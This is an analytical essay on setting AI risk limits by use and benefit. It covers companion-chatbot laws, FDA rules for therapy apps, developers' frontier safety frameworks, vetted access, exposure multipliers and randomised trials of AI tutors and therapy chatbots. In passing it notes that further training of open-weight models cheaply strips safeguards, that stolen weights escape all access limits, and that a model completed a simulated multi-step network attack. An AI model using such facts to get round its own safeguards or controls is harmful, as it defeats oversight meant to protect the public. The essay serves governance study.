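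The measures legislators chose preserve most of the comfort that lonely users get from AI companions, though legislators don't seem to have weighed that comfort against deaths. A crisis referral takes little away from someone who wants company, and a reminder every three hours takes away less. If a mild safeguard prevents much of the harm, a legislator can require it without deciding how much the companionship is worth.

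This approach is harder to sustain when the harmful feature is also the valuable one. A companion comforts a user by remembering their bad week and asking about it, but the same behavior creates dependence. New York has resolved this conflict for minors by treating dependence as the greater danger. Adults keep access, which is easier to defend because they chose the product themselves. For adults, the states rely on warnings and crisis procedures, and nobody has yet defined how much dependence is too much.

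In New York, a ten-year-old won't be able to get a teddy bear with a companion chatbot from a shop, but may still talk to a chatbot on a tablet if the company has removed the prohibited features. A bear without those features might no longer count as a companion, so the toymaker's best response may be to remove them and sell a less engaging bear.

### When claiming a benefit brings heavier rules

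US law can treat an AI companion that comforts a depressed person very differently from a therapy chatbot that treats depression, even though the two may run on the same model and give many of the same replies. Whether software is a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it to do, which the FDA judges mainly from labels, advertising and other claims.

| How the maker describes the chatbot | Usual position under FDA rules |
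|---|---|
| Treats major depression | A medical device, which normally needs FDA authorisation before sale |
| Helps people relax or manage everyday stress | A wellness product, which normally needs none |
| A friend or a fictional character | Not a medical device |

In 2016, Congress decided that software encouraging a healthy lifestyle is not a medical device if it has nothing to do with diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease. The FDA can restore regulation of some other kinds of excluded software if it finds that serious harm is reasonably likely, but Congress gave it no such power over wellness software. Under the FDA's guidance on wellness products, revised in January 2026, an app may still offer to help with stress but may not claim to treat an anxiety disorder.

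The line depends on more than wording. The FDA also chooses not to enforce device rules against some low-risk software for people with a diagnosed condition, such as an app that teaches a patient with depression one coping skill a day. Apps that do need authorisation can get it. In 2024 the agency cleared Rejoyn, a prescription app for adults with major depression who already take medication. But Rejoyn delivers a fixed programme of exercises and lessons, whereas a modern chatbot can produce almost any reply. When the FDA's advisers met in November 2025 to discuss mental health devices built on generative AI, the agency had not authorised any.

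Woebot is the usual example of the drawbacks of this approach. The psychologist Alison Darcy launched it in 2017 as a chatbot that taught techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, using replies its staff had written in advance. About 1.5 million people used it. The company closed the app on 30 June 2025, largely because of the cost and difficulty of obtaining FDA authorisation, Darcy told the health news site STAT. She also said the technology was moving faster than the regulator, which had not worked out how to handle the newer models she wanted to use.

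A founder's account of why her product failed needs some caution. Woebot had operated for eight years without FDA authorisation, and its scripted replies by then competed with free chatbots that could talk about anything. Still, her account illustrates a real incentive. A company that tests its chatbot on depressed patients and wants to advertise the result takes on years of regulatory work. It could avoid that work and reach the same patients by never testing the chatbot and calling it a friend.

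Some states have widened the gap between the rules for AI therapy and those for companion chatbots. In August 2025 Illinois banned companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. A depressed person there can still confide in a companion chatbot, as long as nobody has advertised it as therapy.

This is close to the reverse of a use-dependent limit. Strictly, the FDA's rules raise the burden of proof for a chatbot that claims to provide therapy, rather than lowering the risk limit. The agency may accept more side effects from an effective treatment than anyone would accept from a toy. But the practical effect can be much the same as a lower limit, because a company that can't afford the proof can't sell the treatment, and its potential patients use something that nobody has assessed.

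### Do stronger claims justify stronger rules?

The main defence of the present line is that people rely more on an app that claims to do more. Someone who believes that an app treats depression may put off seeing a doctor, while someone who thinks of it as a game probably won't. Suppose two chatbots run the same software and each have 10,000 severely depressed users, but only the first promises to help. If 30% of the first group and 5% of the second delay treatment, and one in 100 of those who delay is seriously harmed, the first app causes 30 serious injuries and the second causes five.

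Buyers are also poor judges of medical claims. People can tell within a week whether a companion amuses them, but they can't easily tell whether it has treated their depression, since many episodes lift without treatment. A regulator that checks the claim gives them information they couldn't get alone. It can check a definite claim because such a claim names a condition and an outcome that a trial can measure.

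These are good reasons to demand proof from anyone who promises a cure, but weaker reasons to demand almost nothing from everyone else. People can come to rely on a chatbot that promises no cure, because its memory, constant availability and affectionate replies encourage them to. The harm also depends on the number of users. If the companion in the example had 200,000 severely depressed users instead of 10,000, the same 5% would lead to 100 serious injuries, more than three times as many as the therapy app caused.

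A better arrangement would separate the two duties. Any chatbot that many people confide in would have to meet basic safety requirements, whatever its maker calls it, and a maker that also claimed to treat an illness would have to prove that claim. SB 243 partly imposes the first duty, because it requires every companion platform in California to have a suicide-prevention procedure. Companies don't have to show before launch that the procedure works, but from July 2027 they must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

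## Can a developer set different limits for different uses of one model?

A developer can set different limits for different uses of one model as long as it controls who has access and what they can do with it. It can't do this for harms that come from the model being available at all. For example, one customer may use a general-purpose model to write jokes and another may use it to design a drug, while a criminal may use the same model to write malware or a spy may steal it. A limit on the joke app or the drug project would not prevent the malware or the theft.

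The useful and harmful abilities are also often the same. A model that helps chemists avoid toxic compounds can help someone else find them, so a developer can't always remove the danger without losing the benefit.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that risk-management standards normally begin with a system's intended use, which is hard to define for a general-purpose model. The NRC had a similar difficulty with the tritium marker because it could not foresee the marker's end uses.

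Koessler and colleagues would hold developers to a risk threshold mainly for single events that cause large-scale harm, where no company further down the chain could be held accountable instead. A company that builds a scan reader on someone else's model can be held accountable for missed tumours, but there is no such company when a stranger uses the model directly to attack a power grid. One objection to holding developers to a risk limit is that a model is like electricity, whose supplier can neither foresee nor prevent every misuse. Koessler and colleagues think this objection is valid but shows only that regulators must specify which harms count.

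### Thresholds based on what a model can do

Developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger safety measures. OpenAI, for example, treats a model as "High" capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help creating known biological or chemical threats. Testing a model's abilities is easier than estimating how many people it will harm. But the risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can get it, and how well society defends itself.

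Koessler and colleagues propose deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A company or regulator would state the acceptable risk, for example a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 that the model leads to an attack killing more than 1,000 people. Analysts would then map the steps from the model's abilities to that harm. They would set the capability threshold at the level of ability where the risk would exceed the limit without further safeguards, and identify the safeguards that would bring the risk back within the limit.

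They want risk thresholds to inform this choice but not determine it, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. There have been few accidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about potential attackers.

Benefit can enter this procedure at two points. Greater benefit can justify a looser risk threshold when the threshold is first set. Koessler and colleagues also accept that a company might later find one of its capability thresholds too lax to keep risk acceptable, yet leave it unchanged because the capability is so beneficial. This later decision is harder to defend, because the company would be judging its own product after seeing the risk estimate. One of their main arguments for risk thresholds is that limits fixed in advance prevent this kind of motivated reasoning. They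 also think regulators have a better claim than companies to set risk thresholds, since much of the harm would fall on the public and companies have less incentive to take it into account.

### Benefits in the developers' frameworks

The large AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set out their capability thresholds and the measures each threshold triggers. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026) compared the first three versions in the table.

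| Developer | Framework | Role of benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.2 (April 2026) | A 2025 version weighed risks and benefits in defining deployment standards |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Thresholds depend on dangerous abilities; vetted access is one of the safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 (September 2025) | The company balances "safety with innovation", by no stated method |
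| Meta | Frontier AI Framework (2025) | The company assesses benefits alongside risks |

These general statements about weighing don't set one limit for drug design and another for joke writing. They could hardly do so, because the frameworks contain no complete risk limit to adjust. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, meaning the most risk it will accept, and none expressed its tolerance as a combination of probability and severity.

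OpenAI and xAI describe how severe a harm must be to meet their thresholds, but neither states what probability of such harm it would accept. OpenAI considers harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack. Either company could use the same wording whether it accepted a 1-in-100 chance or a 1-in-a-million chance, so outsiders can't tell whether it has loosened its limit because of a claimed benefit.

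Stelling and colleagues graded only published commitments, and a company's internal practice may be better or worse. The low scores they gave also partly reflect how new the field is. But a company that wants credit for accepting more risk for a good cause has to disclose how much more risk it accepts.

Ziosi and colleagues consider formal cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety decisions under great uncertainty, particularly when some harms can't be quantified and many of the benefits are public goods. They list the choice of a better method as an open problem.

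Benefit has little visible role in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers of the most powerful models can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the Code requires signatories to set criteria for accepting risk that include a safety margin. The margin must allow for changes in the model, weaknesses in the assessment and safeguards that may fail. These are all reasons to make a limit stricter, and none concerns how useful the model is. Signatories still write their own criteria, so a developer could consider benefit when choosing them, but it would have to defend that choice because the Code also requires it to report its reasons for releasing a model.

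### A baseline that keeps rising

Several developers judge their models by marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a stated baseline such as the tools already available. This is a sensible starting point because if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, withholding a model prevents little harm and loses its benefits.

Whether a model meets a limit on added risk depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose a company will release any model that adds no more than five deaths a year to the number that existing models cause. If it releases ten models and compares each with the one before, together they could add 50 deaths a year without any of them breaking the rule. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk grows without anyone noticing. If the company instead compared every model with the risk before the first release, the first model could use up the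 whole allowance.

Marginal risk has been compared with a principle in European transport regulation, under which a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. But the transport rule allows no increase in risk, so applying it repeatedly can't make travel more dangerous. If a rule allows a small increase each time, those increases can add up to a large one.

Competitors can also raise the baseline. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's 2025 framework lets the company cite a small increase in risk relative to competitors when justifying a deployment. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario. Before version 3 of its policy, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones, though it would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government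 to act. If every company adopted such a clause, one careless release could loosen the limits for all of them.

OpenAI avoids part of this problem in its biology threshold by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021. But a fixed baseline can hold back a model whose dangerous knowledge has since become easy to find. The company that keeps the stricter baseline then loses customers to its rivals and may prevent little harm.

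An increase also has to be measured in absolute terms. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

A developer that uses marginal risk should measure benefit against the same baseline, because comparing total benefit with added harm would lead it to approve almost anything. Suppose a model brings 60 units of benefit and adds only 2 units of harm, because a rival's model already gives criminals most of the same help. The rival's model probably gives honest users most of the same help too. If it already provides 59 of the 60 units of benefit, the new model adds 1 unit of benefit and 2 of harm, so the developer should not approve it.

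### Different access for different users

A developer that controls access to its model can let vetted users do things that it blocks for everyone else. For example, the model might help a hospital's security team find a flaw in the hospital's network but refuse the same request from an anonymous user.

OpenAI launched a programme called Trusted Access with GPT-5.5 in April 2026, after classifying the model as High capability in cybersecurity. In one test, GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in two of ten attempts. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released the same month, completed it in six of ten. But Anterola and colleagues note that Anthropic's policy had no cybersecurity threshold for that result to trigger.

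Access tiers are the closest thing AI developers have in practice to use-dependent limits, because people with valuable work to do get abilities that the public does not. But fuller access doesn't necessarily mean a looser risk limit. A hospital gets fuller access partly because its work matters and partly because it is unlikely to attack anyone. If vetting works well, the hospital's version may cause less harm than the public one despite having fewer safeguards. The risk limit depends on the use only if the developer would accept more remaining risk from the hospital than from, say, an equally trustworthy games company.

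### The exposure multiplier

Anterola and colleagues offer a way to compare forms of access. They estimate the harm a model would do if anyone could use it online, then multiply by a number for each other form of release:

harm under a form of release = exposure multiplier × harm under public access.

The multiplier for public access is 1. It is higher for open weights, where the developer publishes the numbers that make up a trained model so that anyone can download, run and alter it. It is lower for vetted users because fewer attackers gain access, and the developer can limit and monitor how the model is used. The table gives the estimates for cybercrime by people using a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview.

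| Form of release | Exposure multiplier | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8bn |
| Public online access | 1 | $67.9bn |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3bn |
| Vetted users only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32bn |
| Inside the company only | About 0 | Under $0.01bn |

The table's structure is more useful than its numbers, because the researchers assumed the multipliers rather than measuring them, and the dollar figures scale with an estimate of what cybercrime costs worldwide each year. That estimate is about $500 billion, but the cost could be as low as $100 billion or as high as $1 trillion.

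The main estimate also leaves out benefits, such as the help that a model able to break into networks can give defenders in finding weaknesses first. The researchers calculated that if defensive AI prevented three-quarters of the added harm from common attacks such as phishing, the figure for public access would fall from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion. That would still be far above their rough benchmark of $1 billion, which comes from a California law on catastrophic incidents.

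A developer that wants to set limits by use therefore has to account for the benefits itself. Suppose public release of a model would bring 60 units of benefit and 100 units of harm a year. With vetted access, the exposure multiplier is 0.1, so the harm falls to 10. The benefit falls only to 40, because most of the valuable work happens in laboratories and security firms that can pass the checks.

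| | Benefit | Harm | Benefit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | 60 | 100 | −40 |
| Vetted access | 40 | 10 | +30 |

Under a rule that benefit must exceed harm, only vetted access passes. If more than one option passes, a developer should compare them. Suppose the public benefit were 120 instead of 60. Public release would then pass too, with a net benefit of 20, but vetted access would still be better, with 30, because opening the model to everyone would add 80 units of benefit and 90 of harm. Each widening of access needs its own justification, since otherwise the benefit from careful users can offset the harm from careless access.

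### Leaks, mistaken vetting and open weights

The case for vetted access weakens if thieves might copy the model. A stolen model would be much like one with open weights, so in this example it would do about 200 units of harm a year. If the yearly chance of theft is p, the expected harm is

10 × (1 − p) + 200 × p.

This stays below the benefit of 40 only if p, the chance of theft, is less than about 16%. Nobody can recall a stolen model, and if it went on doing 200 units of harm a year for five years, p would have to be below about 3%. A developer with a good list of approved users but poor computer security could therefore fail the test.

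Vetting can also admit the wrong people. In the example, vetted access stops being worthwhile when the multiplier reaches 0.4, but an average well below that can mislead because the people who get through are not a random sample of attackers. Sophisticated groups can set up front companies, take over approved accounts or recruit insiders. Anterola and colleagues assume a multiplier of 0.001 for low-skilled attackers and 0.09 for those with the resources of a state. If sophisticated groups would do most of the damage, vetting prevents a larger share of attacks than of total harm.

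Stricter checks can lower the net benefit because they also turn away honest users. If the checks reduced the harm from 10 to 5 but the benefit from 40 to 30, the net benefit would fall from 30 to 25. Small hospitals and independent researchers would probably lose access first, since they find it hardest to prove who they are and how well they protect their accounts.

To bring the estimated cybercrime below $1 billion a year, vetting and other safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what it would be with public access. A developer can't show that its programme achieves this by calling the programme "trusted". Anterola and colleagues want independent auditors to check. The auditors would need to know how often identity checks accept impostors, how often attackers take over accounts, and how much misuse the monitoring misses.

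Open weights remove the developer's ability to set limits by use. In their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain that a single release reaches every kind of user at once, and the developer can't admit some and exclude others. They wrote it for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that itself publishes open-weight models. They think capability thresholds may need to be lower for open models than for closed ones. They also want developers to test the most dangerous version that a skilled team could make by training the model further, because such training can cheaply remove safeguards.

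Openness has benefits that vetted access can't fully replace. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone, and researchers can inspect the model directly. But even if openness raised the benefit in the example from 60 to 90, the harm would be 200, so the release would still fail. A weaker model that would do only 20 units of harm under public access would do 40 with open weights, so its open release could pass if the benefit were still close to 90.

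Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. Vetted security partners tested it first, then more people got access, and the company published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Staging gives defenders time to prepare and lets a developer stop the release if the tests go badly. But the different limits for different users last only until the developer publishes the weights, after which it can't withdraw the model from anyone.

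### A ceiling for the model and limits for its uses

A workable arrangement would have two levels. A fixed ceiling would cover all the serious harm that might result from the model's existence and availability, whoever caused it. Under that ceiling, each use would have its own limit, which could be looser for more valuable work.

Parts of this design already exist. Koessler and colleagues describe how regulators combine two thresholds, as in the ALARP framework, and note that other rules could apply to risks that fall between them. Tse and colleagues would suspend the release of a model that crosses a red line, and allow restricted access for particular users or purposes when the risk is lower but still serious. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) also recommends fixed thresholds for unacceptable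 risk. It quotes official US guidance that when risks are unacceptable, "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until the developer can manage them.

Suppose the ceiling for a model is 30 units of expected harm a year. The developer might divide it like this:

| Source of harm | Limit |
|---|---|
| Vetted security work | 10 |
| Vetted biomedical research | 8 |
| Public assistant with safeguards | 7 |
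| Theft, leaks and the company's own use | 5 |
| Total | 30 |

The last row covers harm that does not fall under any approved use. It includes the company's own use because, according to Ziosi and colleagues, developers often use their newest systems internally first, and outsiders know little about how they make such decisions.

The limits have to add up to no more than the ceiling, or a developer could escape it by splitting its business into many small uses. American regulators of rocket launches once had separate limits for debris, toxic gas and blast, each allowing about 30 expected casualties per million launches. In 2016 they replaced these with a single limit of 100 per million for all three combined, which left the total about the same. With a single limit, a newly recognised danger has to fit within the total instead of getting its own allowance.

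Whoever set the ceiling would take benefits into account, but benefits couldn't raise it later. A developer with a promising cancer project couldn't raise the ceiling from 30 to 40, though it could give the project a larger share of the 30. Jones's model supports this kind of ceiling, because when γ is above 1, even unlimited wealth justifies only a limited risk of extinction.

The ceiling also determines how widely a developer can offer the model. Dividing the ceiling by the harm expected from public access gives the highest permitted exposure multiplier, here 30/100, or 0.3. If the next model would do 300 units of harm under public access, the highest permitted multiplier falls to 0.1. As models become more capable, the developer must restrict access further or strengthen its safeguards, unless society's defences improve as quickly.

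Such a ceiling is only as reliable as the estimates it is based on, and a developer has an incentive to make them low. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors and asking different people to estimate different steps of an attack, so that nobody can easily steer the final figure. A capability threshold can serve as a backup because it would work even if the dollar estimates were wrong. Anterola and colleagues would require stronger safeguards as soon as tests showed that a model could complete the whole simulated network attack at all.

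The ceiling would sometimes block worthwhile uses. Suppose the developer has reached its ceiling of 30 units of harm, and a drug company proposes a project with 20 units of benefit and 4 of harm. The project is worth doing on its own, but the developer must first make room for it. It could improve its safeguards, or remove a novelty feature that brings 5 units of benefit and 4 of harm. The developer should first remove the use that brings the least benefit for its harm. This gives it a reason to compare its uses honestly, but also to inflate the benefits of whichever use earns it the most money.

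A ceiling for each model doesn't limit the total harm across companies. If 20 developers each released a model at the ceiling of 30 units of harm a year, the models could together cause 600 units a year, even though every developer had kept within its limit. No developer can prevent this alone, because it doesn't control what its rivals release. A regulator could lower the ceiling as the number of capable models grew, or set a total for the whole industry and divide it among the companies.

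## How can a claimed benefit be tested?

A regulator can test a claimed benefit much as it tests a medicine, by comparing people who have the product with similar people who don't. It can't rely on the developer's word, because developers gain by exaggerating if a larger benefit allows more risk. Suppose a regulator lets a medical AI cause one death for every ten lives it saves. If a company persuades the regulator that its system saves 200 lives a year when it saves only 100, the system will be allowed to cause 20 deaths a year instead of 10.

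Honest mistakes also loosen limits. Suppose 100 products all do slightly too little good to qualify for a looser limit. If every company's estimate contains some random error, some estimates will be high enough to qualify. The regulator would then give looser limits only to products whose benefits the companies had overestimated.

### What a sound claim needs

A company should state which outcome it expects to improve before it runs a test, or it can pick whichever result looks best. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), researchers randomly gave 75 students on a mathematical proof course early access to AI help, while 78 others waited. The early group handed in better homework. After adjustment for earlier results, it scored about 2.5 points lower on the next exam, which everyone took without AI, though the gap was small enough to be due to chance. A company could truthfully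 advertise the homework scores even though the early group had apparently learned no more than the others.

The test also needs a fair comparison. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a maths tutor called Goblins that a school district in Arizona offered to 6,000 pupils. Those who solved at least two problems a week went on to score higher than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. But keen pupils may practise more and would have done well anyway, so the study can't show that Goblins caused the difference. Randomly choosing who gets the product solves this problem.

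Even a randomised trial can overstate a product's benefit if the other group gets nothing. The relevant comparison is with the best alternative people could realistically have. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutoring for the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate study, with both human tutoring and no tutoring, and found equivalent gains from the AI and human tutors. In online therapy for social anxiety, Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026) reports that participants expected to improve more with a human therapist's feedback, but their anxiety fell almost as much with feedback from AI. An AI that matches a human professional is worth much more to someone who would otherwise have no help than to someone who already sees a professional.

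A claim should also specify who gains. Barshay's *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (2026) describes a trial in which teachers saved time, but their students found the classes less interesting and felt less motivated. Similarly, *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites data on 22,000 developers whose individual gains from AI persisted, while bugs and the time spent reviewing code grew several times faster. A survey of only the people who saved time would miss these problems.

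Researchers then have to check how long the gain lasts. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, let some undergraduates use AI while they studied an unfamiliar topic, then tested everyone without it. Students who had used AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The gain was still there a week later, but a week is much shorter than a degree, so this result doesn't show whether the gain would last through one.

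Finally, the assessor should have no stake in the result. In Britain, for example, the minister who decides whether a radiation practice is justified must be separate from its promoters. Independence matters even if nobody falsifies data, because a study produces many numbers and someone must choose which to emphasize.

### How the FDA and NICE ask for evidence

Since 1962, American law has required drug companies to provide "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled studies by qualified experts that a drug has the effect they claim. For decades the FDA usually expected two convincing trials, but since 1997 the law has let it accept one trial with confirmatory evidence.

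The second trial reduces the chance of a false success. By the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has about a 1-in-40 chance of appearing to work in one trial. Its chance of appearing to work in two independent trials is 1 in 40 × 40, or 1 in 1,600.

This standard has two limitations as a model for AI. The FDA often accepts a comparison with a placebo, so it can approve a new drug that is no better than existing ones. The standard also applies to drugs, whereas most AI medical devices in the United States reach the market because their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. Showing this often doesn't require a trial of whether patients end up healthier.

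The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses health technologies for England, matches the evidence it asks for to the claim. Its evidence standards framework for digital health products has three tiers.

| Tier | What the product does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Saves staff time or money, with no direct effect on patients' health | Rota software |
| B | Helps people communicate, keep records or look after their health | Symptom diary |
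| C | Guides care, diagnoses or treats | Scan reader, therapy app |

For tier C, NICE expects a good study with a relevant comparison, in a setting similar to British health care. It asks for less in the lower tiers. The framework guides people who buy technology for the health service, so a company that sells an app directly to the public can ignore it.

Tiers let a company avoid the burden of proof by claiming less, as with companion chatbots. A use-dependent limit would change that incentive if the strictest limit applied to any product without a proven benefit. A company that called its chatbot a friend would then avoid the trial but have to make the chatbot safer.

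### Programmers who thought AI had sped them up

The clearest warning against relying on users' own reports comes from METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 experienced programmers work on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether the programmer could use AI. The main tools were Cursor Pro and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, according to *IACDM* (2026).

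The programmers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer with AI. Outside experts had also expected savings, with economists predicting 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The trial shows that even confident, skilled users can be wrong about whether a tool helps or hinders them. It doesn't show that AI slows programmers down today. The sample was small, the true slowdown could have been anywhere from 2% to 39%, and later tools have far surpassed the early-2025 ones it tested.

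In August 2025 METR began a second experiment with newer tools. It included ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that the returning programmers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. The new programmers took 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these figures unreliable, and probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks in case they had to do them without AI, and one admitted avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. The experiment therefore missed many of the people and tasks for which AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people.

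In a survey published in May 2026, METR found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower estimates of the increase in the value of their work, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the 2025 trial.

The best time for a randomised trial is before a product becomes popular, because once people depend on it, few are willing to join a comparison group that goes without it.

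### Three AI tutors with different results

Three randomised trials reported in 2026 tested AI tutors and reached very different answers.

| Trial | Students | How they used AI | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 1,763 pupils aged 13 or over | In pairs, in lessons led by a teacher | +0.26 in maths |
| Tennessee | Struggling pupils in 18 middle schools | An optional tutor beside practice problems | +0.06 to +0.08 a year in maths |
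| University of Maryland | 2,379 undergraduates | An optional assistant on the course website | −0.37 in final grades, among sections of the same course |

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes the Sierra Leone trial. Half of 48 classrooms used Google's Gemini in two of their four weekly maths lessons for eight weeks, while the rest had ordinary lessons. Google had a stake in the result, but it registered the plan in advance and paid an outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, to write and run the tests. The firm scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini.

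The gain went mostly to pupils who were already good at maths. By the trial's estimates, a pupil one standard deviation above average would gain about 0.45, while a pupil one standard deviation below would gain only about 0.06. The tests came straight after the lessons, so nobody knows whether the gains lasted. The AEA RCT Registry lists 1,423 pupils with complete results, about a fifth fewer than enrolled.

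The trial compared Gemini with normal teaching, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from Gemini rather than the tablets, the pair work or the novelty of both. Ordinary maths software on the same tablets might have achieved some of the same gain, and the Tennessee trial gives a reason to take that possibility seriously. This matters if a ministry is choosing between Gemini and ordinary software.

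In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested Khan Academy's practice software with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, over two school years. The comparison group had their usual remedial lessons, which often included other software. The gains were small and similar to those other research had found for Khan Academy without AI. The median pupil messaged Khanmigo on only a third of practice days and mostly ignored it after making a mistake.

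The programme could still be good value at about $15 a pupil a year, against several thousand dollars for intensive human tutoring. But most of that value probably came from the practice problems, so it can't be credited to Khanmigo as a benefit of AI. Oreopoulos and Low also estimated a gain of 0.14 for a pupil who took part actively for a full year. Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, called this "the number I want to anchor on" in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. The estimate is legitimate, but it is about twice the gain from offering the programme to a typical eligible pupil, which is what a school would buy.

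In the Maryland study, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly chose which of 30 instructors would add an AI assistant to their course websites. Students in the courses with the assistant got lower grades and took much less part in online course activities. When courses without an exact match were included, the estimated fall in grades was 0.29 and less certain.

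Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students offered the assistant ever opened it. If the whole effect came through those students, each would have had to lose about 1.9 standard deviations (0.29 / 0.15), enough to fall from the middle of the class to the bottom 3%. Yet 40% of the users had tried the assistant only once. Something else probably explains much of the gap, such as chance differences between two groups of 15 instructors. The trial is therefore weak evidence that the assistant did harm, and it doesn't support a claim of benefit either.

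Another university trial, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite. Instructors designed their own AI tools, such as practice tutors and role-playing exercises, and the researchers randomly chose which classes would use them immediately and which a term later. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.06 to 0.59. The trial was too small to show which tools had worked. Contractor and Reyes combined 14 other studies and found an average gain from AI of 0.19 standard deviations.

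A regulator shouldn't grant AI tutors in general a looser risk limit based on the best trial, because the benefit seems to depend on the teacher, the lesson and whether students use the tool at all. A company selling the same model for unsupervised homework would need separate evidence.

### A therapy chatbot compared with a waiting list

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) describes the first clinical trial of a therapy chatbot built on generative AI. The researchers studied 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, giving 106 of them a chatbot called Therabot and putting the other 104 on a waiting list. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell on average by 51% among users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety.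 Concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% in the eating-disorder group.

These percentages overstate Therabot's effect, because people on the waiting list improved too. After eight weeks, users with depression had improved by about 7.9 points on a 27-point scale, and those still waiting had improved by about 4.2. Therabot accounts for only the difference of 3.7 points, a little under half of the users' improvement. That is still a substantial effect for people with no other treatment, and almost three-quarters of the users had none.

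The university's account also compares the results to those of the best outpatient therapy. No one in the trial received such therapy, so that comparison relies on studies of other patients. The team that built Therabot also ran the trial, and its staff watched the conversations. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies. The trial is therefore evidence about a chatbot supervised by clinicians. Heinz said that no generative AI was ready to work alone in mental health.

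A smaller trial, *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026), compared a specialised therapy chatbot with both ordinary ChatGPT and no chatbot. It assigned 147 adults to one of the three for three weeks. On one of two depression scales, both chatbot groups did better than the group without one, by similar amounts (0.47 and 0.44 standard deviations). Neither chatbot clearly helped with anxiety or general well-being. A pilot this small could easily miss a moderate difference between the chatbots, but on this evidence the therapy app's maker could claim almost no benefit beyond what ChatGPT already offers.

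The wider evidence is also modest. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 20 trials in which generative AI reduced depression by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The range was from almost zero to 0.41, and a stricter calculation gave a range that included zero. Only two of the trials had a low risk of bias, and few followed patients for more than three months.

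### Hurricane forecasts

The benefit of weather forecasting is one of the easiest to check. Forecasters record each prediction before the storm arrives. Anyone can then measure the storm's path and compare the prediction with rival forecasts of the same storm. This test doesn't require recruiting volunteers or withholding anything from them.

When Google launched its Weather Lab website in 2025, it said its AI model predicted a storm's path five days ahead about as accurately as the main European forecasting system did three and a half days ahead. Outsiders can check such claims. After each season, the US National Hurricane Center compares its official forecasts, and those of the models it consults, with what the storms did.

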